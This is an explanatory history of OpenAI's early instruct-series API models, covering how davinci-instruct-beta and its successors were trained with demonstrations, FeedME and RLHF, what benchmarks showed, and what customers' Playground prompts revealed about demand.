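# OpenAI's Instruct-Series API Models, 2021–2022: davinci-instruct-beta, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002

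## GPT-3 on the API before instruction training

OpenAI's instruct-series models were language models further trained to follow customers' written instructions. The company sold them through its API from January 2021, before it released ChatGPT. The three main ones, davinci-instruct-beta, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, descended from GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI published in 2020. In March 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) described how OpenAI had trained GPT-3 with reinforcement learning on human preferences, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. OpenAI also used that name more loosely for the instruct models on its API, although it trained none of the three main ones with reinforcement learning.

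### The API of June 2020

OpenAI opened the API (application programming interface) on 11 June 2020. A customer's program sent it text, called the prompt, and got back more text, called the completion. Customers could also type prompts on a web page called the Playground. OpenAI (2020) described the service as "text in, text out" and offered it for virtually any task in English, whereas most AI systems did one job. OpenAI gave both commercial and safety reasons for never giving customers the model itself. On safety, it said it could cut off a customer who used the API for spam or harassment, but could not take back a model that people had downloaded. At first, OpenAI accepted only qualified customers and reviewed each application before it could go live, and the first two months were free, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*.

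The API offered GPT-3 in several sizes. *Few-Shot Semantic Parsing with Language Models Trained On Code* (2021) lists them from smallest to largest as Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci, and adds that OpenAI might change the models from time to time. OpenAI did not say how big each one was. EleutherAI, a group of researchers who build open language models, estimated the sizes by running the four models on standard tests and comparing the scores with those in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible ending to a passage, Davinci scored 78.1%, close to the 78.9% reported for the model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Ada scored 43.4%, close to the 43.6% for the 350-million-parameter version. Babbage and Curie were close to the versions with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. EleutherAI acknowledged that this was not "ironclad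 evidence", but the scores match closely across several tests and there is little reason to doubt the estimates.

### Why a request had to look like a document

GPT-3 predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. During training, the model receives text, mostly from the internet, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that did come next. After enough training, the model can usefully estimate p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁), the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far. A model with only this training is called a base model.

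To produce a completion, the API draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the prompt, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until it reaches some limit. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the API always takes the most likely token. At higher settings, it can also draw less likely tokens, so the same prompt can give quite different completions.

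This procedure trains the model to continue a prompt with text that might plausibly come next, not to treat the prompt as a request. OpenAI's documentation for two later base models, including the *davinci-002* page, describes such models as "not trained with instruction following".

In one example, Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story in French about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 returned three more writing assignments in French, none of which mentioned a frog. The first was to write about a child who wants to know all about the games of the gods and ends up inside one of their tales, the second about a young man's adventure in a distant age, and the third about a schoolchild whose imaginary friend makes time travel possible. This is a reasonable continuation, because a web page that opens with a writing assignment may well be a list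 of them. Given the same prompt, the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model wrote the story. Its frog is lost and worn out, has heard that a time machine is among the best ways to travel, jumps into one, and is soon hurrying through the sloping streets of the ancient city.

Ouyang and colleagues chose that prompt to illustrate the point but did not select among the outputs, and they say that GPT-3 could manage such tasks with more careful prompting. The InstructGPT model they used was trained with reinforcement learning, so the frog example shows a problem with base models but is not evidence about davinci-instruct-beta or its successors.

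More careful prompting meant writing the start of a document that the desired text would naturally continue. Someone who wanted a frog story could write the first few lines and let the model carry on, or paste in two finished frog stories and leave space for a third. A prompt that includes worked examples is called a few-shot prompt. OpenAI had this use in mind from the start, and its launch post told customers they could "program" the API by showing it a few examples, with success depending on the complexity of the task. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), had tested the model with no examples, with one, and with as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. As models got bigger, performance rose steadily without examples and faster with many.

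Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that in at least some cases the examples in a few-shot prompt help the model locate a task it had already learned in training, rather than teaching it the task on the spot. They showed that a well-worded prompt with no examples could beat a few-shot one by a significant margin. If they are right, much of what GPT-3 could do depended on how the prompt was worded.

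Writing prompts took skill that few people had. In *Base Models vs Post-Training*, Mayne, OpenAI's first prompt engineer, recalls being the person colleagues came to when they could not get what they wanted out of a model. One trick was to set a scene, such as telling the model that it was a physics professor at a leading university and that a student had just asked the following question. Mayne enjoyed the work but also calls it "a terrible situation for the rest of the world". Mayne is fond of base models and was looking back years later, but the account fits with what customers did. Ouyang and colleagues mention that users did not often submit plain instructions to the regular GPT-3 models, which suggests that users had learned not to bother.

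By a rough measure, good prompting closed some of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT but left most of it. Two of the InstructGPT paper's authors each spent an hour with GPT-3, competing to find the best prefix, a block of text put before a user's request so that the model would follow it. Labelers, the contractors OpenAI hired to write and judge answers, then compared outputs. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a few-shot prefix 71% of the time.

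### Fine-tuning, reward models and RLHF

The alternative to better prompts was to change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little more, after its main training, on a much smaller and more focused set of text. In the InstructGPT project, fine-tuning the largest GPT-3 on written answers took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing (one such unit is a day's work at a quadrillion operations per second), compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) argues from the small scale of the extra training that it mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to draw out with prompts alone. Reynolds and McDonell had concluded something similar about prompts.

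A demonstration is an answer written by a labeler to show how the model should respond to a given prompt. The GPT-3 paper also uses the word for the worked examples in a few-shot prompt, which don't change the model's parameters. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does change them, by training the model to imitate a set of prompts and labeler-written answers. The model still predicts the next token, but in text where a proper response follows each request.

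Writing good answers is slow, and recognizing them is often easier, so a reward model is trained on people's rankings of outputs. Labelers rank several outputs for the same prompt from best to worst, between four and nine in Ouyang and colleagues' version. OpenAI then trains a separate model that takes in a prompt and an output and returns a single number, the reward, which should be higher for the output that people preferred. The difference between two rewards represents the log odds that a labeler would pick one output over the other. Equal rewards correspond to a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 corresponds to about 73%.

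Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is the reinforcement-learning algorithm that puts the rewards to work. The language model writes an output, the reward model scores it, and PPO adjusts the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Left alone, this can go wrong, because the reward model is only an approximation of what people like and some outputs score well without being any good. So Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model where the process began. For a prompt x and an output y, the quantity that PPO pushes up is

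r(x, y) − β log [ π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ]

where r is the reward, the two π terms are the probabilities that the model in training and the original SFT model give to the output, and β sets how heavily drift counts. (In the version that they meant by "InstructGPT", they also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text, to stop the model from getting worse at other tasks.)

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) consists of collecting human comparisons, training a reward model on them, and then using PPO. Some people also use the term for any training that depends on human ratings. OpenAI trained text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 with a method it called FeedME, which is supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers rated 7 out of 7. The two models were therefore trained with RLHF only in the broader sense, because FeedME does not use PPO.

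OpenAI knew how to do RLHF in the narrow sense well before it sold an instruct model. Researchers had first developed the technique for simulated robots and Atari games. In September 2020, OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers started with a model fine-tuned on Reddit summaries, collected pairs of summaries from various sources, and had people choose the better of each pair. They trained a reward model on these choices and used PPO to optimize the summarizer against it. They could then repeat the process with new summaries. The first instruct model, which reached the API four months later, was trained only on demonstrations.

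### The models and their dates

Much of what OpenAI disclosed about how it trained individual API models comes from one documentation page from late 2022, the "Model index for researchers". *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces two of its entries, which list the training methods as FeedME for text-davinci-002 and PPO with reward models for text-davinci-003. The index also introduced the name GPT-3.5 for a series of models trained on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021.

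The release dates are less well documented. OpenAI has said that it deployed its first instruct model in January 2021, but did not name the model. It is fairly safe to assume that this was davinci-instruct-beta, the earliest in the line. The best evidence for text-davinci-001's date is OpenAI's announcement on 27 January 2022 that instruct models had become the API's default, which also does not name the model. OpenAI presented text-davinci-002 in a post about editing and inserting text, together with code-davinci-002, the new version of its code-writing model Codex. A user's forum post, *Edit, Insert, and Completions in GPT-3*, gives the release date as 15 March 2022.

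The date for text-davinci-003 comes from a saved copy of the API's model list in GPTProject's *模型* ("Models"), where the model's creation timestamp converts to 28 November 2022. Such timestamps need some care because the older ones cannot be release dates. The same list dates davinci's creation to April 2022, almost two years after customers began using it.

In the table, "documented" means OpenAI or someone writing at the time stated the fact outright, and "inferred" means it has to be worked out from other evidence.

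| Model | Release date | Base model | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 11 June 2020 (documented) | Itself a base model, GPT-3 (documented); 175 billion parameters (inferred) | Next-token prediction (documented) |
| davinci-instruct-beta | January 2021 (month documented; match to this name inferred) | GPT-3 (documented) | SFT on demonstrations (documented) |
| text-davinci-001 | By 27 January 2022 (inferred) | GPT-3 (documented) | FeedME (documented) |
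| code-davinci-002 | 15 March 2022 (documented) | Itself a base model, GPT-3.5 series (documented) | Next-token prediction on text and code (documented) |
| text-davinci-002 | 15 March 2022 (documented) | code-davinci-002 (documented) | FeedME (documented) |
| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 (inferred) | GPT-3.5 series (documented) | RLHF: PPO with reward models (documented) |

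## davinci-instruct-beta: the first instruct model, January 2021

OpenAI trained davinci-instruct-beta by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations alone, as *Do large language models and humans have similar behaviors in causal inference* (2023) notes.

### Where the first prompts came from

OpenAI needed instructions to train a model to follow them, but GPT-3's customers had sent very few. Ouyang and colleagues give invented but realistic examples of customers' prompts to GPT-3 and to the later instruct models. A GPT-3 customer who wanted a simple summary might write that a second grader had asked what a passage meant, paste in the passage, and end with "I rephrased it for him in plain terms", leaving the model to continue the text. A customer of an instruct model could just ask for a summary for a second-grade student. OpenAI could collect requests like that once customers had an instruct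 model to use, but it needed some to train the first one, so it paid labelers to write prompts as well as answers.

The labelers wrote three kinds of prompts. For "plain" prompts, they made up any task they liked, as long as the tasks were varied. For "few-shot" prompts, they wrote an instruction and several query-response pairs for it. For "user-based" prompts, they worked from what people said they wanted to build when they applied to join the API's waitlist.

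Because the applications were confidential, OpenAI had one labeler read a list of them and turn them into vague, high-level tasks, removing anything specific to a particular applicant. For example, an application to draft replies to complaints for a named hotel chain might become the task of answering an unhappy customer. Other labelers then wrote prompts for the tasks. These were the only prompts directly linked to customers' needs, but they reflected what applicants planned to do with GPT-3, not what they ended up doing. Ouyang and colleagues do not say how many prompts of each kind the labelers wrote.

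Over the whole project, OpenAI hired about 40 labelers through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked model outputs, and OpenAI compared their choices with its researchers'. Candidates also wrote answers to some delicate prompts, which the researchers scored out of 7, and said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. OpenAI looked for roughly 75% agreement and an average score of 6, but made the final choice subjectively.

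OpenAI told labelers working on training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. They had to infer what the writer of a prompt wanted and skip the prompt if the task was very unclear. OpenAI revised its written guidance during the project, so the people who wrote the first demonstrations may have worked from a somewhat different version.

### How one instruction became several training examples

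When a labeler wrote a few-shot prompt with an instruction and K query-response pairs, OpenAI could turn it into K training examples. In each example, the model had to answer the query from a different pair, with the other K − 1 pairs in the prompt as context.

Suppose a labeler wrote the instruction "Give the sentiment for a tweet" and supplied four tweets with the correct labels, so that K = 4. The instruction appears at the top of every example, and the rest looks like this:

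| Training example | Worked examples in the prompt | Tweet to classify | Answer to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tweets B, C and D, with labels | Tweet A | Positive |
| 2 | Tweets A, C and D, with labels | Tweet B | Negative |
| 3 | Tweets A, B and D, with labels | Tweet C | Negative |
| 4 | Tweets A, B and C, with labels | Tweet D | Positive |

This multiplication helps explain why 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts in the InstructGPT paper's SFT training set came from labelers and only 1,430 from customers. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the few-shot prompts that labelers wrote at the start of the project. If every labeler prompt had come from an instruction with five pairs, the labelers would have written 2,259 instructions. The true number is unknown because the paper gives neither the usual K nor the share of few-shot prompts. The paper also describes the method as sampling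 different sets of examples for the same instruction, which could produce more than K training examples. Either way, the 11,295 prompts represent far fewer separate task ideas.

The lengths of the texts fit this explanation. Labeler-written prompts had a median length of 324 tokens, and their answers had a median of 18. Customer prompts had a median of 67 tokens, and the answers labelers wrote for them had a median of 39. A prompt made up of labeled tweets would be long and have a very short answer. Much of the material for teaching GPT-3 to follow instructions was therefore probably in the few-shot format that customers were supposed to no longer need.

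OpenAI trained the beta on a subset of these demonstrations. The customer prompts in the full set came from people who were already using the beta in the Playground, so its first version must have relied on prompts written by labelers. Labelers' prompts also seem to have been sensitive less often than customers' prompts. Labelers marked 0.9% of the SFT training prompts as sensitive, compared with 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts, most of which came from customers.

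### The loss that the model minimizes

Supervised fine-tuning needs a number that measures how far the model is from reproducing a demonstration. This number is the loss. Ouyang and colleagues do not write out a formula for it, but the standard one for a prompt x and a demonstration y of T tokens is

L(θ) = − Σₜ₌₁ᵀ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and p_θ is the probability the model gives the labeler's next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. Training adds up the logarithms of these probabilities, flips the sign of the sum, and changes θ slightly to make the result smaller.

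In the tweet example, the answer "Positive" might be a single token. If the model gives it a probability of 60%, the loss is about 0.51. At 95% the loss is about 0.05, and at 1% it is 4.6. The loss for a longer answer has one such term for every token. During training, the model always receives the labeler's earlier tokens as input, even where it would have written something else.

This is the same calculation as in GPT-3's original training, applied to different text. It has no term for whether an answer is true or useful. If a labeler writes "Theo" when asked for a baby name, the loss penalizes the model for preferring "Alfred", although the user might have been just as happy with that name. The penalty would be the same if the model had given that probability to a ridiculous answer instead. The model learns what good answers look like only from the labelers' examples, which is one reason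 OpenAI went on to use ratings and rankings.

The formula counts only the tokens of the answer, but a developer can also give the prompt's tokens some weight. OpenAI's fine-tuning service had a setting for this, "prompt_loss_weight". *Self-Instruct* (2022), which fine-tuned GPT-3 on instructions that GPT-3 had generated, set the weight to 0 because that worked better. The choice could have mattered a good deal for the instruct models, because labeler-written prompts averaged 437 tokens and their answers 38. If every token had counted equally, more than nine-tenths of the tokens the model learned to predict from those examples would have been prompt tokens. OpenAI has not said what weight it used.

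### Settings and findings from the paper's SFT models

OpenAI never published the training settings for davinci-instruct-beta. The InstructGPT paper gives settings for SFT models that OpenAI trained on the fuller set of demonstrations. These show how the company approached the same kind of training, but the beta's settings may have been different.

Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for 16 epochs, or passes through the training set. They used a dropout of 0.2, which randomly switches off a fifth of the signals that each layer adds during training, so that the model does not rely too heavily on any of them. For the 175-billion-parameter model, they updated the parameters after every eight examples and set the initial learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to 5.03 × 10⁻⁶. The rate then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of that value. For the models with 1.3 and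 6 billion parameters, they used batches of 32 examples and a learning rate almost twice as high. They had tried five learning rates for the largest model and seven for the others.

OpenAI trained the SFT models for sixteen epochs, even though they began to overfit after the first. They kept getting better at reproducing the training answers, but their loss rose on the validation set, a group of demonstrations kept out of training to check whether a model is learning something general. Overfitting is normally a reason to stop, but with further training the outputs received higher scores from the reward model and people liked them more.

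The way validation loss is calculated may explain this. It depends on the exact words a labeler chose, whereas people reading the output care whether the answer is good. If the held-out answer is the name "Theo", the surer a model is of "Alfred", the higher its loss, even if Alfred is also a good name. More training could therefore make the model overconfident about particular words while also making it more reliable at doing what the prompt asked. Ouyang and colleagues report the pattern but don't test this explanation. They responded to the pattern by picking their final SFT models by reward-model score, which had predicted human preferences better than validation loss.

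OpenAI could hardly have chosen the first beta in the same way. About 80% of the prompts used to train the paper's reward model came from customers, who could send them only after the beta was on the API. OpenAI might have had an earlier reward model, but it has not mentioned one in connection with the beta.

Supervised fine-tuning also took much less computing than reinforcement learning. PPO training for the largest InstructGPT model used 60 petaflop/s-days, about twelve times as much as training the largest SFT model. (PPO started from a separate model rather than the 16-epoch one. The researchers had fine-tuned that separate model for two epochs with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in.) For a company that already had GPT-3, good demonstrations were the scarce resource in making an instruct model.

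### How good the beta was

The closest published evidence of how labelers would have rated the beta is their ratings of the paper's SFT models. From least to most preferred, the order was plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with a well-chosen few-shot prefix, the SFT models, and the models trained with PPO. PPO improved a lot on supervised fine-tuning, with labelers preferring InstructGPT's outputs to those of the largest SFT model 73.4% of the time.

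The same tests suggest that the choice of demonstrations mattered more than their number. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of public research datasets with instructions added, using about a million examples from each. The SFT model was trained on fewer than 13,000 prompts, yet labelers preferred its outputs about 70% of the time against the FLAN model and 73% against the T0 model. The researchers point out that public datasets tend to contain tasks that a computer can easily score, such as classification, and lack the variety of real requests.

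Supervised fine-tuning had a weakness. In one experiment, models had to continue sentence openings, some of them toxic. Among three models of the same size, the SFT model wrote the least toxic continuations, but they also fit the openings least well, and labelers ranked them lowest. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model's responses may have been very short or degenerate. Short responses would not be surprising, since the typical labeler-written example it learned from had an 18-token answer. The beta had learned from fewer demonstrations than this model, so it was probably no better, though OpenAI published no direct comparison.

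Outside researchers tested the beta itself. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) compared it with davinci on three multiple-choice tests, MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects), CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and OpenbookQA (elementary science). The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the prompt listed the choices in a line after the question. Random guessing would score 20% on CommonsenseQA and 25% on the other two.

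| Test | davinci, no examples | Beta, no examples | davinci, one example | Beta, one example | davinci, eight examples | Beta, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 34.7 | 37.0 | 38.1 | 38.6 | 40.3 | 40.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 38.0 | 52.2 | 51.3 | 60.6 | 57.3 | 62.1 |
| OpenbookQA | 34.8 | 41.6 | 41.7 | 44.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 |

The beta's lead was largest when the prompt had no worked examples. It shrank as the researchers added them, and on MMLU it disappeared. The researchers also measured how much probability each model gave to the listed answers rather than to other text. On MMLU, davinci gave the listed answers 39% with no examples and 80% with one, while the beta gave them 69% and 85%. One worked example therefore did much of what fine-tuning had done, which was to make the model more likely to respond with one of the listed answers.

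When the researchers left the CommonsenseQA answer choices out of the prompt and checked which answer each model gave the highest probability, davinci scored 58.2% with no examples and the beta 59.2%. davinci evidently had the knowledge to do about as well as the beta, and listing the choices had lowered its score. This is good evidence for OpenAI's view that fine-tuning on demonstrations mostly brings out abilities that the base model already has.

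The comparison is limited because the researchers queried the models between January and May 2023, after OpenAI had released several versions of the beta. They also did not regard any of their base and instruct models as a clean before-and-after pair. Multiple-choice questions are also a weak test of writing stories or emails, where a model's response to a bare instruction matters more.

### Documentation, versions and early users

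OpenAI told customers very little about how it had made the beta. On its documentation page for the "Instruct Series", it described the models as "better at understanding and following your instructions" and as a step towards safe models aligned with human interests. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021) quotes this description and reports that no paper or technical documentation accompanied it at the time.

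One study tested whether models understood their prompts, using natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers used davinci instead of the Instruct Series because they could not find out which datasets and prompts OpenAI had trained the Instruct models on. If those models had already been trained on the task, a test with no examples would not have compared them fairly with models that had not. The researchers also worried that others would be unable to repeat their results, because OpenAI released at least two Instruct models one after another while they were writing, with no assurance that the older one would stay available.

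Their experience with davinci shows why customers might have wanted something easier to use. On one inference test, they could match the GPT-3 paper's zero-shot result only by copying its exact prompt. With any other wording, including clear instructions, the model did no better than chance. They also could not fine-tune a full-size model themselves. OpenAI's fine-tuning service then accepted only models of up to about 6.7 billion parameters and allowed ten training runs a month. Customers who wanted the largest GPT-3 to follow instructions needed OpenAI to train it.

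OpenAI continued to revise the beta, and at least one later version had its own name, davinci-instruct-beta-v3. OpenAI apparently did not publish what had changed. Ouyang and colleagues write that the earlier instruct models whose customer prompts they collected were trained only on demonstrations. This probably includes v3, but they do not list the versions.

One benefit developers noticed was the price. The API charged for every token in the prompt and the completion, so each example in a few-shot prompt added to the cost of every request. In a forum post, *Is davicinci-instruct-beta-v3 cheaper?*, a developer who was generating synthetic datasets estimated that v3 with short instructions cost about a fifth as much as davinci with few-shot prompts. The estimate is plausible even at the same price per token. For example, a 400-token prompt with a 50-token answer uses five times as many tokens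 as a 40-token instruction with the same answer. The developer also thought v3 was much better at following simple instructions, and wondered whether OpenAI had published a list of its improvements.

Instruct training could also let a customer use a smaller model. OpenAI offered an instruct version of Curie, the second-largest GPT-3 model on the API. *I2D2* (2022) tested three models on writing generic statements, which are general claims about a kind of thing, such as that birds can fly. The Curie instruct model, perhaps one twenty-fifth the size of davinci, produced valid statements 60.6% of the time, compared with 53.3% for davinci and 81.9% for the Davinci instruct model. These results may not apply to the beta, because the researchers called the models "curie-instruct" and "davinci-instruct" without giving versions, and by 2022 those names could have meant later instruct models. They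 also wrote that OpenAI had trained the models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which was not true of the beta.

OpenAI widened access to the beta on 18 November 2021 by removing the API's waitlist, so developers in supported countries could sign up and start experimenting immediately (OpenAI, 2021). It listed the Instruct Series among the past year's improvements and said tens of thousands of developers were already using its platform.

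## What customers' prompts showed about demand

Once davinci-instruct-beta was on the API, OpenAI could collect customers' real requests instead of relying on labelers to imagine them. It kept tens of thousands of the prompts people typed into the Playground to train and test later models. Ouyang and colleagues published a breakdown of these prompts, which gives an early look at what people wanted from a general-purpose model that followed instructions. However, the figures are harder to interpret as a measure of demand because OpenAI made some choices to suit training rather than market research.

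### How OpenAI collected the prompts

OpenAI used only prompts from the Playground, not those that customers' own software sent through the API, because consent was easier to get from Playground users. Every time someone in the Playground switched to an instruct model, a pop-up warned that OpenAI might use prompts sent to these models to train future ones. OpenAI also posted a similar warning in its developer Slack channel when it launched the beta. The end users of a customer's app would have seen neither notice.

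OpenAI then cleaned the data. Ouyang and colleagues write that they filtered out training prompts containing information that could identify a person, whereas OpenAI's January 2022 announcement describes human annotators removing that information before adding a prompt to the training set. The researchers also removed near-duplicates by looking for prompts with the same long opening, and capped each customer at about 200 prompts. The paper gives this cap per user ID in one place and per organization in another, which could matter for a company with many employees on the Playground.

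OpenAI also split the data by customer, so that no customer's prompts appeared in both the training set and the sets used to evaluate the models. Good performance on a held-out customer's prompts therefore could not come from training on that customer's other prompts.

The use-case figures come from the data for the reward model, which included 26,584 customer prompts for training and 14,399 for validation. Customers contributed an average of 5.35 prompts each to the training set and 27.96 to the validation set. Dividing the totals by these averages gives about 5,000 customers in the training set and 515 in the validation set. The heavy users in the validation set were therefore roughly 9% of the customers but supplied 35% of the prompts, which gave them a lot of influence on the overall percentages.

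### What people asked for

Labelers sorted the prompts into ten use cases that the researchers had drawn up. The table's examples are based on the invented but realistic prompts in the paper. The median lengths come from a separate breakdown, which may cover a slightly different set of prompts.

| Use case | Share of prompts | Median length in tokens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | 52 | Write a Facebook ad aimed at parents |
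| Open question answering | 12.4% | 18 | Who built the Statue of Liberty? |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | 36 | Suggest ten science fiction books to read next |
| Chat | 8.4% | 240 | Reply as a sarcastic, reluctant chatbot |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | 99 | Translate a sentence into Spanish |
| Summarization | 4.2% | 284 | Sum up a customer-service chat, including any complaints |
| Classification | 3.5% | 124 | Rate the sarcasm in a text from 1 to 10 |
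| Other | 3.5% | 72 | "start with where" |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% | 166 | Give the moral of the story supplied |
| Extraction | 1.9% | 149 | List the place names in an article |

Generation, which covers requests for new text, made up 45.6% of the prompts. The category is very broad. The paper's examples include a bedtime-style story, an advertisement, a detailed email reply based on a few bullet points, and rap lyrics about a news article. The figure therefore combines customers who have little in common, such as a company that wants advertisements and a person who wants rap lyrics.

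Many customers also specified what the answer should look like. Labelers found explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs, in 26.3% of the reward model's training prompts and 28.9% of its validation prompts. They counted safety constraints separately and found them in only 0.4%. About a fifth of the training prompts came from labelers, so these percentages describe customers' prompts only approximately. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that even their largest InstructGPT model did worse when a prompt combined several constraints, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

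### How the form of a request changed

Ouyang and colleagues list sample prompts for the instruct models and GPT-3 separately. The two lists cover similar tasks, but the prompts often look quite different.

| Task | Written for GPT-3 | Written for the beta |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | The heading "indie movie ideas", followed by two ideas, one about a would-be shaman and one about juggling | "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career" |
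| Rewriting | A sentence in nonstandard English with its standard version, then a second sentence with the standard version left blank | "Rewrite the following text to be more light-hearted", followed by the text |
| Fiction | The opening of a scene in which someone startles a character called Casey, broken off in mid-sentence | A request for a short story about a bear who goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home |
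| Extraction | A text followed by the label "Keywords:" | "Extract all place names from the article below", followed by the article |

The GPT-3 customer who wanted film ideas had to come up with two before the model could add a third, and the prompt didn't specify how many more it should write. The person asking about their career could request five. The extraction instruction also names the kind of word the customer wants, which the GPT-3 prompt's "Keywords:" leaves unspecified. Tone is even harder to convey by example. Someone who wanted GPT-3 to make formal writing more light-hearted would probably have needed to write a light-hearted passage first.

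Customers kept some of their old habits. Both lists include a chat prompt that begins by describing a helpful, creative, clever and very friendly AI assistant. The beta's list also has a news article followed by "Tl;dr:", an old way to get a summary from a base model, and the GPT-3 list has the plain instruction "Name some rare gems". Labelers marked 15.5% of the reward model's training prompts as written in a continuation style, which asks the model to continue a text. Researchers made up the sample prompts to resemble real ones, so the lists can only illustrate the change. Ouyang and colleagues do not report how many customers wrote few-shot prompts before and after they had an instruct model.

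One sample prompt for the beta is a request to look up "cowboy" on Google and return the results, which the model could not do. When a model accepts requests in ordinary English, people have few clues about which ones it can carry out.

### The comparison with academic instruction data

FLAN and T0, the academic collections that OpenAI tested against its own demonstrations, lean towards tasks that a computer can score, such as classification and question answering. Those two uses made up only about 18% of the Playground prompts, while generation and brainstorming made up about 57%.

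Ouyang and colleagues gave the GPT-3 models they fine-tuned on these collections a reasonable chance. They cut T0 from 96 million examples to 1 million, close to FLAN's 1.2 million. They saved copies of each model during training and chose the one that their reward model scored highest on their validation prompts. Both chosen copies had seen 896,000 examples. The FLAN model's score had stopped improving after about 400,000, so longer training would probably not have helped.

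Even so, the FLAN model won only 29.8% of its comparisons with the largest SFT model, and the T0 model only 26.8%. They did worse against InstructGPT, which labelers preferred to FLAN 78% of the time and to T0 79% of the time.

On a seven-point quality scale, the FLAN and T0 models scored higher than plain GPT-3 but only about the same as GPT-3 with a good few-shot prefix. Training on about a million academic examples therefore improved responses to customers' prompts roughly as much as adding a block of text that a researcher had found in an hour of trying.

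OpenAI concluded that the FLAN and T0 data were "not fully representative" of how people used deployed models. That seems right, but the experiment does not show that the mix of tasks is why the two models lost. The SFT model had not seen many customer requests either, and many of its labeler-written prompts were probably in the few-shot format, which closely resembles an academic task. It also had another advantage because labelers from the same team wrote its training answers and judged the results. A model trained on dataset answers might lose for being too terse even when it was correct.

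Separating these explanations would take another experiment, such as having labelers write new answers to a sample of FLAN's prompts. Ouyang and colleagues did not report one. They also suggested that academic datasets have too little variety in their inputs, which fits the SFT model's success better than the mix of tasks does.

OpenAI used only customer prompts for PPO, and the resulting models did worse on several academic tests. One was SQuADv2, which tests whether a model can answer questions about a passage and recognize when the passage doesn't contain the answer. With no worked examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 scored 64.3, the SFT model 57.7, and the PPO model 43.7. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into PPO raised the score to 59.9. OpenAI called this kind of loss an "alignment tax". The loss suggests that customer requests and academic tasks called for different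 behavior, and Ouyang and colleagues thought that the most broadly capable instruction-following model would be trained on both.

### How far the prompts represent demand

People who write prompts for an instruct model may write prompts that suit it, so Ouyang and colleagues thought their training prompts probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. They repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results did not change significantly, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

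This is a good reply to the question of which model people preferred, but it is less helpful for finding out what they wanted to do, because GPT-3's customers had also adapted to their model by choosing tasks they could get it to perform. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" does not break the GPT-3 prompts down by use case, so readers can't check whether generation was just as popular before the beta or whether people asked for more of it because the beta was good at it.

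The customers were also an unusual group. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waitlist that began with its own employees, which biased the group towards people in the company's networks. They wrote almost entirely in English. A language classifier identified about 96% of the whole dataset as English, and the researchers thought the true figure might be 99% or more.

Leaving out production traffic creates a bigger problem, because a prompt that someone tried once in the Playground counts as much as one that a company went on to run thousands of times a day. Removing near-duplicates may have made this worse. A company sorting tweets with a few-shot prompt would put the same instruction and examples above every new tweet, and OpenAI's check would catch most of these as duplicates, while prompts from someone asking for a different story each time would pass. The process probably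 removed more classification and extraction prompts than generation prompts. This is sensible for training, since the hundredth copy of a prompt teaches the model very little, but it means that the 18% figure could understate how much customers used the API for routine sorting and answering. OpenAI didn't publish enough to estimate by how much.

Labelers saw only the prompts, not who had written them or for what product. OpenAI at first asked them to mark potentially harmful outputs, but stopped because they had to speculate too much about how someone would use the text, especially since the prompts came from the Playground. Labelers marked 7.9% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous, and agreed about which output was better roughly 73% of the time. To save money, OpenAI had only one labeler judge most comparisons.

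These problems affect the preference results more than the use-case table. It is usually possible to tell a request for a summary from a request for a story without knowing who sent it, but much harder to decide which of two advertisements the customer would prefer. Even a perfect guess would capture only the customer's wishes. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a company that wants a model to keep people on its platform for as long as possible, which may not be what those people want.

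### Comparison with later ChatGPT use

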